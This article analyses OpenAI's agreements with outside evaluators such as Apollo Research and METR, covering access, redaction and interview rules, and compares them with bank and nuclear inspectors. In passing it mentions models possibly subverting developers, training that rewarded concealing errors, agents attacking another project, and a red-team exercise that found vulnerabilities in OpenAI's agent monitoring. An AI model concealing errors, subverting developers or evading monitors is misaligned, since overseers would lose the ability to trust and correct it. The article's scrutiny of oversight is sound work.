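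| OpenAI and METR | Two assessments, the second agreed only provisionally | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | – | Reports to come |
| OpenAI and Transluce | – | Approved models and safety documents, to find gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests | Those OpenAI has approved | Reports to come |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | – | The internal activity of models, including during training | OpenAI's researchers, its main audience | Some of what it learns |

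Apollo's agreement has the most detailed public terms. The team will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that it has not occurred during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. These are good claims to test because each could be false.

OpenAI has also agreed to provide most of the access Apollo Research had asked for. Apollo had argued that an outside assessment of a training run might examine checkpoints, transcripts, training tasks and rewards, as well as how the developer responded to warning signs. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will get the results of reinforcement learning, with available reasoning and rewards, and will be able to query intermediate checkpoints. This access is limited to agreed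 claims, models and periods.

OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has promised not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. But some information would be both intellectual property and unfavourable, such as a reward formula that encouraged cheating. OpenAI decides which reason applies, and Apollo has no tribunal where it could contest that decision.

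The rules on publication have a similar weakness. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details from its reports, including evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can then explain how the deletion affects the conclusion, as thezvi records. Suppose Apollo found that 3 per cent of training tasks had rewarded a model for concealing errors, and OpenAI had the figure and the examples removed. Readers would still learn Apollo's conclusion, but they couldn't check the evidence for it. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is better because they agreed beforehand which categories of information could be removed, when neither knew which findings would be embarrassing.

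METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. It can set its own priorities within that run, which gives it more freedom at OpenAI than the other three have. It also plans a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the first assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed. California's attorney general says that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control at OpenAI, according to ITPro. OpenAI may well contest that number, but a study of one run could miss problems that arose in others.

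Goodfire's role is closer to a supplier's. It makes tools for examining models' internal activity, and OpenAI's researchers will use its findings to improve their models. thezvi thinks this looks like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may still be valuable for safety, but counting Goodfire as one of four independent assessors makes the programme look broader than it is.

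### Whether this is what an employee can see

Critics immediately complained that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's Slack channels. An ordinary employee would have a Slack account and could talk to colleagues without approval. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes a similar case and also objects that OpenAI has set different terms for each group. The magazine discloses that its publisher is suing OpenAI, but the terms it criticises are in the companies' own announcements.

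OpenAI's replies are partly persuasive. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the assessors get deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most to the claims under study. A spokeswoman said there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. She added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can ask OpenAI for statements about what they have learned informally.

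OpenAI could also have argued that narrow access is safer. If each group sees only what its own question requires, no outsider can put together the whole recipe for a model. Apollo Research follows the same principle in its own office, where it says it aims to share sensitive information with as few people as is practical. Four groups with precise questions might also learn more about those questions than six people trying to follow everything at a company.

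That argument is a much better reason to limit documents than to let the company choose whom Apollo interviews. Suppose 100 employees work on the systems Apollo is studying, five of them know of a serious problem, and Apollo has time to interview 20. If Apollo drew the names at random, it would have about a 68 per cent chance of interviewing at least one of the five. If OpenAI draws up the list, it is likely to pick people who know the official account well, even if it doesn't mean to mislead anyone. Apollo may suggest names, but this helps only if it already has some idea who knows what.

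The rule for employees who are not on the list is worse. If one of them approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. A worried engineer would have to reveal himself to OpenAI to speak to the assessors, and most would presumably keep quiet. Dropping this rule would add little risk to OpenAI's trade secrets, since the assessors already owe it confidentiality and cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI confirms it or other evidence supports it.

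The absence of standards is also a weaker excuse than it was in September. By the time OpenAI signed, Anthropic had worked for a month under terms that let its staff talk to METR much as they would to a colleague. A month was probably too short to show whether the terms were safe, but OpenAI could have tried them with one small team.

thezvi notes that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge, which he takes as a sign of retreat. That is a reasonable suspicion, though OpenAI calls this a first phase, and Apollo describes its own pilot as a first step towards broader access.

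Neither company has so far shut out a group for publishing bad news. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* reached an unfavourable verdict, and five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI signed its agreement with METR less than four weeks later. This is mild evidence that evaluators can be candid without losing access, but both companies were under heavy public pressure that autumn and would have looked bad if they had dropped METR. Their behaviour when fewer people are paying attention will be better evidence.

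### What a government inspector could add

Unlike these evaluators, an official with statutory powers would have the right to enter, to insist on seeing something, and to stay.

The European Central Bank (ECB) has a right to enter the large banks it supervises, and it decides when to inspect them and whom to send. If a bank resists, national authorities must help the inspectors get in and can seal the premises. The bank can comment on the draft report, but the inspectors decide what to change. By contrast, an evaluator under contract to an AI company needs the company's consent for each new subject. Apollo could not use its agreement with OpenAI to investigate an attack by agents from another project, because the agreement covers only the claims and models that OpenAI accepted. OpenAI invited investigators in after the Hugging Face incident, but it might not have done so if Hugging Face had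 not noticed it.

The right to insist matters most in routine inspections. Suppose the inspector in the earlier example asks for the code that calculates rewards, and the company says that it is intellectual property. Under Apollo's terms, he could propose another way to answer his question, and if that failed, he could tell readers what he had been unable to check. A government official could demand the code, and the company would have to hand it over or persuade a judge to excuse it from doing so. Many disputes would never reach a judge, because a company that expects to lose is more likely to negotiate.

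METR already has better terms on publication than American bank examiners and the federal testing centre, which publish little or nothing of what they find. If a statute gave inspectors strong powers of entry but kept their reports confidential, the public might learn less from them than it will from METR. Legislators who copied the rules for nuclear plants or banks should therefore add Anthropic's rule on publication and have a judge settle disputes over redactions.

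Companies have said least about the right to stay. Apollo's four months may be enough to judge one training run, but someone else would have to find a problem that first appears in the fifth month. No reported term obliges either company to renew an agreement. A contract cannot make evaluators as permanent as a resident inspector at a nuclear plant, but it could make their departure harder to hide. The company could promise 90 days' notice, access to its systems until the last day, and a final report in which the evaluators list their unfinished questions. If OpenAI then chose not to extend Apollo's stay, the public would at least know what Apollo had still wanted to examine.
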